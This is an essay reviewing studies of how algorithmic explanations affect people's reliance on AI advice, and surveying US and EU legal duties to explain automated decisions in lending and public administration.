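Staff at the fashion company Tapestry decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares two algorithms that gave these staff recommendations and performed similarly. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, one was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which the staff could follow. The other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data, along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to interpret. Each algorithm supplied the recommendations for half of the decisions.

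When the staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and performed better with it. They often overruled the interpretable algorithm, which led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees, in 31 sessions, to find out why. When the simple algorithm made a surprising recommendation, staff tried to work out the reason for it. They often made up a story about the algorithm's inputs and outputs, decided that it had gone wrong, and overruled it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. A loan officer might do the same if she saw that the scorecard had deducted 80 points for missed payments and persuaded herself that this applicant's missed payments didn't really count. Tapestry's staff could not troubleshoot the opaque model in this way, and they were reassured to know that respected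 colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

The result is harder to interpret because the opaque model had the colleagues' endorsement and used more information, so the two algorithms differed in more than how easy they were to understand. The experiment is good evidence that staff will follow an algorithm they don't understand, and that they may second-guess one they do. It is weaker evidence that a company could raise acceptance by hiding how its existing algorithm works.

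At Zara, another fashion retailer, clearer information had the opposite effect. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied a tool that recommended clearance prices to Zara's managers. According to IESE Insight, most managers departed from its advice more often when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, and those who had overruled the tool most began to follow it more. However, this feedback described the managers' results, not the tool's calculations. It could help managers see whether overruling the tool had increased revenue, which they could not have learned from a description of the algorithm.

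Hospital staff can also use a system heavily without understanding it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who worked with TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked fixed thresholds like the hospital's previous alert. They didn't think knowing its logic in a particular case would change their decisions. TREWS could show how much each input mattered, but they had little time to look.

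The clinicians had come to trust the system in other ways. They had watched how it behaved with different patients, heard colleagues or department heads recommend it, and seen how its developers had tested it. At clinicians' request, the developers had also held back each alert until the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction, so a doctor who received one could go to the bedside and look for symptoms.

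In later data from five hospitals, staff recorded an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, whereas staff respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts from most such systems. Staff at the five hospitals confirmed sepsis in just 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The hospitals had adopted the system thoroughly, but staff still used their own judgement about each patient. The interviews are less conclusive about explanations, because they covered one hospital and only people who already used TREWS, which excluded any doctor who had rejected the system for its opacity.

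The effect of explanations may also depend on what people already believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports an experiment at six job centres in a European country. A model rated each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, and then scored their confidence in the final rating from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the model's rating, according to SHAP.

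The researchers worked out which features the counsellors seemed to rely on, such as age and whether the person received a particular welfare payment. They then compared cases in which at least four of these features appeared among the model's six reasons with cases in which none did. The difference in confidence between the two groups was 0.28 points larger at the centres that showed explanations. Counsellors' confidence tended to fall when they saw an explanation that shared little with their own thinking.

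An explanation of this kind mostly reassures a counsellor who already agrees with it. She becomes less sure when the model has noticed something she hadn't, which is when she might learn most from it. Wan and colleagues assigned whole centres to see explanations or not, so differences between the six centres could account for some of the result. However, the effect grew with the number of shared reasons, as their theory predicts. They analysed confidence, but did not test whether the explanations led counsellors to keep more of the model's ratings or make better ones.

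### Stated trust and behaviour

People usually say they want explanations. In *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews*, Alamoudi and Solaiman (2026) surveyed 60 people about a proposed system for summarising patients' reviews of doctors. They found that 82% expected explanations to increase their trust, but 85% had never used anything similar. When asked to say in their own words what would attract them to the system, 18 people mentioned ease of use, 10 accuracy and eight explanations. When asked what would put them off, 18 mentioned inaccuracy, 17 complexity and only four a lack of transparency. People seem to express more enthusiasm for explanations when a question mentions them than they would unprompted.

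In a 2025 meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis pooled the results of 90 earlier studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. This correlation does not show that explanations lead people to use a system more. People who already like a system may also rate it as easier to understand.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) compared two versions of a prototype that gave advice on nurses' shift plans, one with explanations and one without. Participants generally welcomed the explanations, and four said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice or trust it. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted, how confident they were, or how they scored the system on a trust questionnaire.

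In the eye-tracking data, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. The paper concludes that reading the explanation had partly replaced checking the plan. A loan officer with two minutes per application could similarly read the reasons beside a score and never open the applicant's file.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test for over-reliance by including advice they know is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some participants could see how the model calculated a price from features such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its inputs and prediction. Those who saw a clear model with two features were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow them significantly more closely.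 People who saw clear models were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, as Bell and colleagues later did when interpretable models confused their participants.

In a 2021 paper, Bansal and colleagues studied people who got advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The AI's advice improved their answers, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

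They also questioned earlier experiments in which explanations had improved decisions, because the AI in those experiments was more accurate on its own than people were, with or without its help. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their results, even an explanation with no useful content. A lender whose model is much better than its loan officers could therefore measure a real gain from explanations and wrongly conclude that the officers had learned to spot the model's mistakes.

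Doctors can also follow bad advice even when they see signs of what is wrong with it. In a trial published in 2023 by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 US hospital clinicians used written case descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own, and by 4.4 points with image explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used.

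The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The explanations highlighted areas that had no bearing on the diagnosis, which gave attentive clinicians some reason to be suspicious. But about two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, and may not have thought to check for it. The trial used written cases, and doctors who can examine the patient might catch more of these errors.

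### Explanations in fluent prose

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested how a language model's written reasons affected 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, students gave five possible treatments a percentage chance of being right, totaling 100%. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without its written reasoning, and could revise their percentages. The recommendations were right 73% of the time, while the students had averaged 62% on similar questions in an earlier test.

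The explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that the model writes equally persuasive reasons in both cases, and readers take a persuasive reason as a sign that the answer is right. The researchers used how far students revised their estimates to calculate how accurate they treated the advice as being. Students treated explained advice as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, figures that are both too high and not very far apart.

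When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation reduced students' accuracy more if the advice expressed uncertainty. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, and by 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. The researchers think the probabilities left students in doubt and the explanation then persuaded them to follow the AI.

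Even students who knew more and were suitably unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points because of explanations when the AI erred, the largest loss of any group. Weaker students who were confident in wrong answers gained the most from explanations, since they had more to gain from changing their first answer. But all the participants were students and the cases were exam questions, so the results may not carry over to experienced doctors who can order another test.

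*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 entries and made 3,002 decisions about which should go forward. Some saw no AI advice, some saw only the advice, and some also saw the reasons for it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the screeners included 72 experts and 156 non-experts.

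Screeners who never saw the AI's recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. Those who saw the recommendations agreed about 75% of the time, with or without written reasons, so most of the increase came from seeing the recommendations. The reasons mainly affected recommendations to reject, which screeners became especially likely to accept.

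Lane and colleagues found that the explanations increased compliance without producing better decisions than unexplained advice. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a newer version of the paper is more negative, concluding that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions but recommendations with written reasons did not. Screeners who read the reasons rejected more entries that a panel of experts thought should advance. The panel is an imperfect standard, since nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. The screeners could hardly have known either, which may be why a confident explanation swayed them.

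Another set of experiments shows that such results can be overstated. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes work by Cohen, Kraus, Feng and Bloch, in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a number for its confidence. In the first version of their paper, the researchers claimed to have found a "Persuasion Paradox". In an August 2026 revision, they dropped the phrase and reported that the differences between their four kinds of support were not statistically significant. If the four kinds were equally good, chance would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%. The researchers concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

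The medical students did worse when probabilities came with an explanation, but Cohen and colleagues showed confidence figures instead of an explanation, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A loan officer who sees only "60% sure" has reason to be careful, but she may forget the number if three paragraphs of reasons follow it.

### Choosing not to look

Explanations can affect decisions only if people read them, and some would rather not. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) asked people to act as loan officers and divide a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. The study had 2,512 online participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). An AI rated one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants chose whether to see the rating and whether to see an explanation of it.

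The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. The gap was wider when pay depended on whether the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* says participants who received $1.00 if the loan was repaid were more likely to look at the ratings than those who received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations.

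The participants seem to have been avoiding information about race and gender in particular. The extra avoidance was strongest when they knew that the explanation might include this information, and it nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Those who learned that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender as a risk became 7.4 percentage points more likely to divide the money equally. A participant who earned more from repayment could avoid this conflict between earnings and fairness by not finding out. When other people were given the chance to fine participants who had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed fines 51% higher on those who had chosen not to know.

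In this experiment, explanations reduced acceptance of the AI's advice because they revealed something that people objected to. A lender that tracked only acceptance would record this as a failure of the explanations, though a regulator might think they had worked. The experiment also suggests that offering explanations may not change loan officers' behaviour much if their bonuses give them a reason not to look at them. Real officers have more than a dollar at stake, and colleagues or auditors may ask them what they knew.

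People can also undervalue explanations when no moral question is involved. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment was the reason for a borrower's high-risk rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because participants could now discount the rating if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after a short tutorial explained this reasoning. A loan officer who has information the model lacks may therefore gain the most from an explanation and still not ask for one.

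### More use and better use

Pooled results give little sign that explanations improve decisions more than AI advice alone does. Schemmer and colleagues combined the experiments available in 2022 and found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but no better than with the advice alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. People working with AI usually outperformed people working alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to this gap.

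Averages like these can hide large effects that cancel out. In the medical-student experiment, explanations helped with right advice and harmed with wrong advice. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, their overall effect on accuracy, in percentage points, is

6.3 × p − 4.9 × (1 − p).

With p at 73%, the gain is about 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time would still produce a gain. Persuasion can therefore be useful when the AI is good, even if it never helps anyone tell right advice from wrong. But while it helps patients whose cases the AI got right, it harms some whose cases the AI got wrong and whom an unpersuaded doctor would have treated correctly.

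Khanna and colleagues calculated that explaining every recommendation gave 52% of the largest possible gain. From the same experiment, they projected that explaining only when the AI was most confident would give 70%, and explaining only to less skilled users would give 75%, but they did not test either policy. The skill-based policy would also be awkward in a hospital, where someone would have to tell senior doctors that they were expected to do better without explanations.

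Heavy use of an AI system doesn't necessarily mean that it is helping people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were given difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining. They were right only about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for accuracy and penalising mistakes made them more careful, but they were still much less willing to decline than people without the AI.

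Real systems are wrong much less often than this, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether AI advice helps overall. It does show that advice can make people bolder even without an explanation. Researchers who compare explained advice with no advice could therefore easily attribute an effect of the advice to the explanation. The MIT Solve experiment avoided this problem by including a group that saw recommendations without reasons.

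### Why the results differ

The effect of explanations on people's reliance on AI seems to depend largely on whether they help users check the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people, who used an AI's help to find the right exit from a maze. In hard mazes, tracing the route unaided took a long time, and people were tempted to accept whatever the AI said. When an explanation marked the route, people could check the AI's answer quickly, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. In easy mazes, they could check just as quickly without an explanation, and explanations made little difference. People also relied less on wrong advice when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

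Few of the explanations in the other experiments were as easy to check as the marked route through the maze. The medical students could read why GPT-4o preferred a drug, but checking its reasoning took much the same knowledge as choosing the drug themselves. The MIT Solve screeners had no correct answer to check against. A loan officer can check "the applicant missed payments in March, April and June" against the dates in the file, but "missed payments lowered the score by 95 points" gives her nothing to look up, even if it describes the model's calculation exactly.

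Knowledge of the subject changes what people do with an explanation, but not in a consistent direction. Tapestry's staff used their knowledge of their stores to second-guess the simple algorithm, which usually hurt the company. The job-centre counsellors felt more confident when the model's reasons matched their own. Among the medical students, those who knew more lost more from wrong advice, partly because they had more correct answers to change. A doctor who knows the subject may be able to spot a bad reason, but only if she suspects there is one.

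Time also matters. The TREWS clinicians rarely opened the feature-importance display, and Zara's managers departed more from the tool's recommendations when they had too many to review. If each explanation takes a minute to read, an officer with 60 applications a day would need an hour to read them all. Unless the explanations save her at least as much time elsewhere, she will probably skim them or stop reading them, and a study that gives people unlimited time would miss this.

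Designers can make people check an AI's advice more, but people may like the system less. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 participants, comparing ordinary explanations with designs that interrupted users, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. The interruptions reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A lender that chose the design its officers preferred could easily end up with the one that helped them catch the fewest mistakes.

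## Whether legal duties to explain reduce deployment

The law may stop a lender from launching a model its officers don't understand, even if they are willing to use it. Current duties to explain in the United States and the European Union differ considerably in what they require, and so in how much they could reduce deployment.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender has to name factors that its system actually scored, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to repayment. The official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. Telling an applicant only that she fell short of the pass mark or did not meet the lender's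 internal policy is not enough.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The refused applicant's notice could list only "number of missed payments" and "debt relative to income." The lender would not need to mention the joint penalty or tell her that she would have passed with one missed payment. She could still use the notice to discover that two of the missed payments belonged to someone else, and Congress intended the notices partly to help applicants find such errors. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that rely on a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

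The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied the rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) bars lenders from using a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders may use post-hoc explanations only if they can check that these are accurate, which the agency thought might be impossible for some models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers lenders that use AI and tick reasons on the agency's sample form. Ticking the nearest reason on the list does not satisfy Regulation B if it is not the real one.

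The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its interpretation, but the duty remains in the Act and Regulation B, which a court could still read as the circulars did. The agency amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes described in Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) concern other matters, chiefly liability for neutral-looking rules that disadvantage a protected group. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges those amendments in court. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) attributes a new "Circular 2026-03" to the agency, but its description so closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular that it may be a mix-up.

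### Getting reasons out of a complex model

A lender that uses a scorecard can see the reasons for a decision from the points. With a neural network, it has to limit the model's complexity from the start, use a post-hoc method to find the reasons, or do both. The law becomes an obstacle to deployment if the post-hoc methods give wrong reasons.

FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies financial technology, tested this with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, who also worked on the comparison of simple and audited lending models. For *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), they tried tools from seven vendors and several open-source tools on four models for approving credit cards. The models ranged from a logistic regression with just over forty features to a neural network with several hundred.

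Nobody knew the complete explanation of the complex models, so the researchers could not check the tools' explanations against a correct answer. Instead, they changed the features that a tool had named as reasons and measured how much the prediction moved. They then repeated this with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the named ones. If the tool had named the real reasons, changing those features should move the prediction most.

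The best tools passed this test, even on complex models. With the worst, changing the features they identified sometimes moved the prediction in an unexpected direction, and changing other features had more effect. The gap between good and bad tools was widest on the complex models. Many SHAP-based tools did well but some did not, so a lender that uses a well-known method cannot assume that its reasons are accurate.

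The good tools still disagreed somewhat about the complex models, partly because many features measured nearly the same thing. The tools agreed much more often once the researchers grouped related features. Lenders already group features this way when they turn them into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear on notices.

How a lender groups features can change what an applicant learns. Suppose a network takes 135 points off someone's score, and a tool assigns 28 of them to payments 30 days late, 22 to payments 60 days late, 20 to payments 90 days late, 35 to debt and 30 to recently opened accounts. Debt is the main reason and new accounts come second if the lender lists each feature separately, but late payments come first, with 70 points, if it groups the three kinds together. The grouped version is probably more useful to the applicant, but the lender decides which features belong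 together.

Combinations of features are harder to explain. FinRegLab describes a model that treats late mortgage payments as a much worse sign when the borrower owes $200,000 than when she owes $50,000. Existing tools can show that late payments and the balance both matter, but they cannot directly identify the effect of the combination. If regulators decided that a notice had to mention the combination, more models would fail to comply. FinRegLab also warns that a borrower who read such a notice might pay down her mortgage and fall behind on her other debts.

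The tests suggest that complex models can meet the present rule. They provide less evidence about whether the notices help applicants, since a tool can correctly name the features that moved a score without telling the applicant what to do next. The researchers also built the four models themselves, and a commercial lender's model could be harder to explain.

### What US lenders did

Lenders adopted machine learning models despite the duty to explain, but slowly. By 2023, according to FinRegLab, lenders were using such models to decide applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on discussions with large banks, attributes the slow adoption to both regulatory and technical considerations. Having to adapt notices and other compliance processes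 can strongly influence when and how a bank adopts a model.

How lenders use machine learning matters as much as when they use it. Some limit the depth of their decision trees or the number of inputs that a network can combine, so that they can explain the results. Banks build models that stay fixed between updates. They rarely use generative AI or models that keep learning from new data in underwriting, because they don't think they can manage the risks. Most of these changes are redesigns, and the banks that make them still use machine learning.

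In FinRegLab's account, adoption was slowest among banks, even though banks and other lenders owe refused applicants the same reasons. The duty to give reasons therefore cannot explain the difference. Banks also have to satisfy supervisors about model risk, meaning the harm a bank could suffer from a faulty or misused model. Supervisors expect staff who did not build a model to test it and to check that it relies on relationships that make sense. Other lenders are not subject to this supervisory guidance, though banks that work with them may ask for something similar.

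The comparison with fraud detection, by contrast, suggests that the notices of reasons required by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act did slow the adoption of machine learning in lending. US financial institutions adopted machine learning for fraud detection decades ago, and a bank that blocks a suspicious card payment does not normally owe the customer such a notice. But a bank usually learns much sooner whether a payment was fraudulent than whether a borrower will repay, so it can test a fraud model faster. Fair-lending law also matters less for fraud detection. Together, the two comparisons suggest that several rules slowed adoption in lending, but neither shows how much any one of them contributed.

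Supervisors' expectations about model risk may be harder to meet. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues examined them in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which helps financial supervisors around the world. They found that the rules seldom mention explainability but often imply it, because a bank can hardly document and validate a model without some account of how it works. A bank that buys a model from a supplier may see little of how it works. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds suitable safeguards.

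That proposal makes sense only if a strict reading of the rules could exclude some useful models, but it does not show that many banks have given up such models. A model-risk rule also requires a different kind of explanation from a notice. A supervisor wants to know how the model behaves across all borrowers and in a recession, and a reason listed in a notice, such as "number of missed payments", does not provide that information.

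### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wallace and Castro worried in 2018 that this phrase was vague.

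In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), nearly seven years after the law took effect, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what the phrase means. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

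A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information she needed. The expert's list consisted of her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over about a year.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation. However complex the system is, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an account of how much the result would have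 changed if the person's data had been different.

That is close to a counterfactual. The lender could probably comply by telling the applicant which data it had used and that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three. It could produce that explanation for a neural network as easily as for its scorecard. The ruling therefore permits models that nobody can fully follow. It is stricter about unfaithful explanations, because the organisation has to describe what it actually did. A plausible letter from a language model would not comply if the decision had some other basis.

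Austrian law had generally denied people access to information when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled that a member state cannot decide this in advance. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This limits the company's risk because it need not give its formula to every applicant, but it can no longer refuse access simply by calling the formula secret.

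A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer make the final decision, but this may not work if the officer nearly always follows the system's score. In a December 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If the officer really decides, Article 22 would not apply, and the lender would still be using the system, though at greater cost.

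Neither ruling prohibits credit scoring. The Austrian authorities wanted an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, and nobody asked the courts to end its scoring business. But the dispute shows how long uncertainty can last. An Austrian court found against the company in October 2019, and more than five years later the parties were still arguing about what it had to explain.

### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right for people significantly affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system. If they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare benefits, and can apply even when a person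 made the final decision. It does not apply where other EU law already gives people the same right.

On paper, Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2026, though the date is not entirely clear because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but only those in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. These include a requirement to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 is in a different chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also reads the amendment as keeping that date for obligations it does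 not mention.

The EU AI Act's duty to explain may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the provision that classifies systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, has been postponed until then. The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for older systems. If an organisation puts a high-risk system into use before that date, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. How these provisions fit together is unsettled. An applicant refused a loan today would have a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

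The exemption could speed up some launches. A lender that wants to avoid the Act's duties has a reason to put its model into use before December 2027 and avoid changing its design afterwards. If launches clustered before the deadline, this would be good evidence that the Act as a whole affects deployment. It would be little evidence of Article 86's own effect, because the same date determines whether a system must meet all the other requirements for high-risk AI.

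The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the amending law that compliance was more burdensome than expected. They blame technical standards that were not ready on time and national authorities that were slow to set up their procedures. They also refer to consultations in which organisations asked for clearer and simpler rules. They did not name the right to an explanation in Article 86 as a cause, and they left that article unchanged.

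### SyRI and the Houston teacher scores

Courts have helped end two public systems that the people affected could not understand or check. These cases are better evidence that a lack of explanation can end a deployment, though other factors contributed to both outcomes.

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud and related offences. It linked public bodies' data on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and flagged people for investigation. The government kept the risk model secret, partly because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It did not tell people when the system had flagged them.

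In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Secrecy was central to the ruling because the judges could not check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. This worried them because the government had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The court also could not verify the government's claim that the system did not use self-learning methods.

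The court also objected to the wide range of data that the law allowed agencies to combine, and to the lack of an independent check before each project on whether combining them was necessary. Publishing the model would not have fixed these problems. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and left open whether SyRI made automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The case was therefore about privacy, and the missing explanation was a large part of why the state could not justify the intrusion. The government did not appeal. Rotterdam had already dropped its own SyRI project in 2019, before the ruling.

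The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a model from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. The district used the scores when deciding whose contracts to end. SAS treated the formula and code as trade secrets, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them.

The teachers' union sued on several constitutional grounds. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected most of them, including the argument that the scores were too poor a measure for the district to use at all, because he thought the constitution allowed a government to use an imprecise measure. But he let the claim about fair procedure go to trial, because a teacher who cannot check a score has no real way to show that it is wrong. He added that the district could fix this by no longer basing dismissals on scores that nobody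 could verify, which would not require SAS to reveal its secrets.

The union and the district settled later that year. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. But it had already let its contract with SAS lapse in 2016, after the school board split evenly on whether to renew it. The lack of an explanation may therefore have done more to prevent the scores from coming back than to end their use.

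In both cases the obstacle for the people affected was secrecy, and nobody established that the models were too complicated to explain. Disclosing the formula to the teachers' experts, or SyRI's risk model to the court, would have answered much of the objection without any new explanation method. Both cases also concern governments. The US constitution does not require a private lender to give its customers due process, so the Houston ruling would not help the refused applicant.

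It is also unclear whether the public lost anything useful. In Houston, nobody outside SAS could check whether an individual score was right, and in The Hague the judges could not check the government's claims about its model.

### Why existing studies cannot isolate the effect

Neither the court cases nor the history of US lending shows how many systems would have gone into use without a duty to explain. Economists have studied the GDPR's effects on a larger scale. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. After the law took effect, EU companies raised less money in fewer deals relative to American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the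 apps in Google's store disappeared and that new releases fell by about half.

These effects are large, but the GDPR changed many rules on the same day, including those on consent. The total would include app developers who gave up because of the cost of handling consent, as well as lenders that could not explain their models. There must have been far more of these developers than lenders, since most apps make no decision that Article 22 would cover. Comparing Europe with the United States does not separate the effect of the duty to explain from that of the other rules, because they all applied in Europe.

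The CFPB's circulars look more promising because they concerned only explanations. If the 2022 circular had discouraged opaque models, lenders might have launched more of them after the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025. But the underlying duty stayed in force, so a careful lender might have changed nothing. A rise in launches could also have come from the government cutting back other fair-lending rules at around the same time, or from rapid improvements in the models.

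Company records can also miss projects that staff drop before formal review. Suppose the lender's staff think of 20 AI projects in a year. They drop eight without writing anything down because they assume the lawyers would object, and the risk committee rejects one of the other 12 for lack of an explanation. A researcher who reads the minutes will conclude that the duty stopped one project in 12, or about 8%. If the staff were right about the lawyers, it stopped nine in 20, or 45%. But some of the eight might have been bad ideas that the company would have dropped anyway, and the staff may have misunderstood the law. Asking the staff later would not settle how many projects the duty stopped, since people tend to remember a respectable reason for abandoning a project.

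If organisations subject to a duty to explain launch fewer systems than similar organisations that are not, the difference includes systems that were never proposed, even though nobody can name them. Janssen and colleagues could similarly see that new apps had become rarer without knowing what the missing ones would have done. A study therefore needs two groups of organisations that differ in the duty to explain and in as little else as possible.

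### A comparison that could

A government could create such groups when it extends a duty to a new kind of decision. For example, if it planned to make letting agencies give reasons when they use AI to turn down a tenant, it could draw lots to decide which regions start this year and which start in two years. The rest of the law would stay the same. Researchers would count the AI systems that agencies in each region put into use, including any launched late or in a simpler form. Companies that operate in several regions would be a problem, because they might follow the stricter rule everywhere.

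This would measure the effect of the duty, but it would not show whether opacity also reduces deployment when no law requires an explanation. To find out, researchers could give half the agencies in each group a tested tool for producing faithful reasons. The invented results below show the share of planned systems that entered use within two years, with 200 planned systems in each of the four resulting groups.

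| | No explanation tool | Tested explanation tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to explain** | 50% | 68% |
| **No duty** | 70% | 72% |

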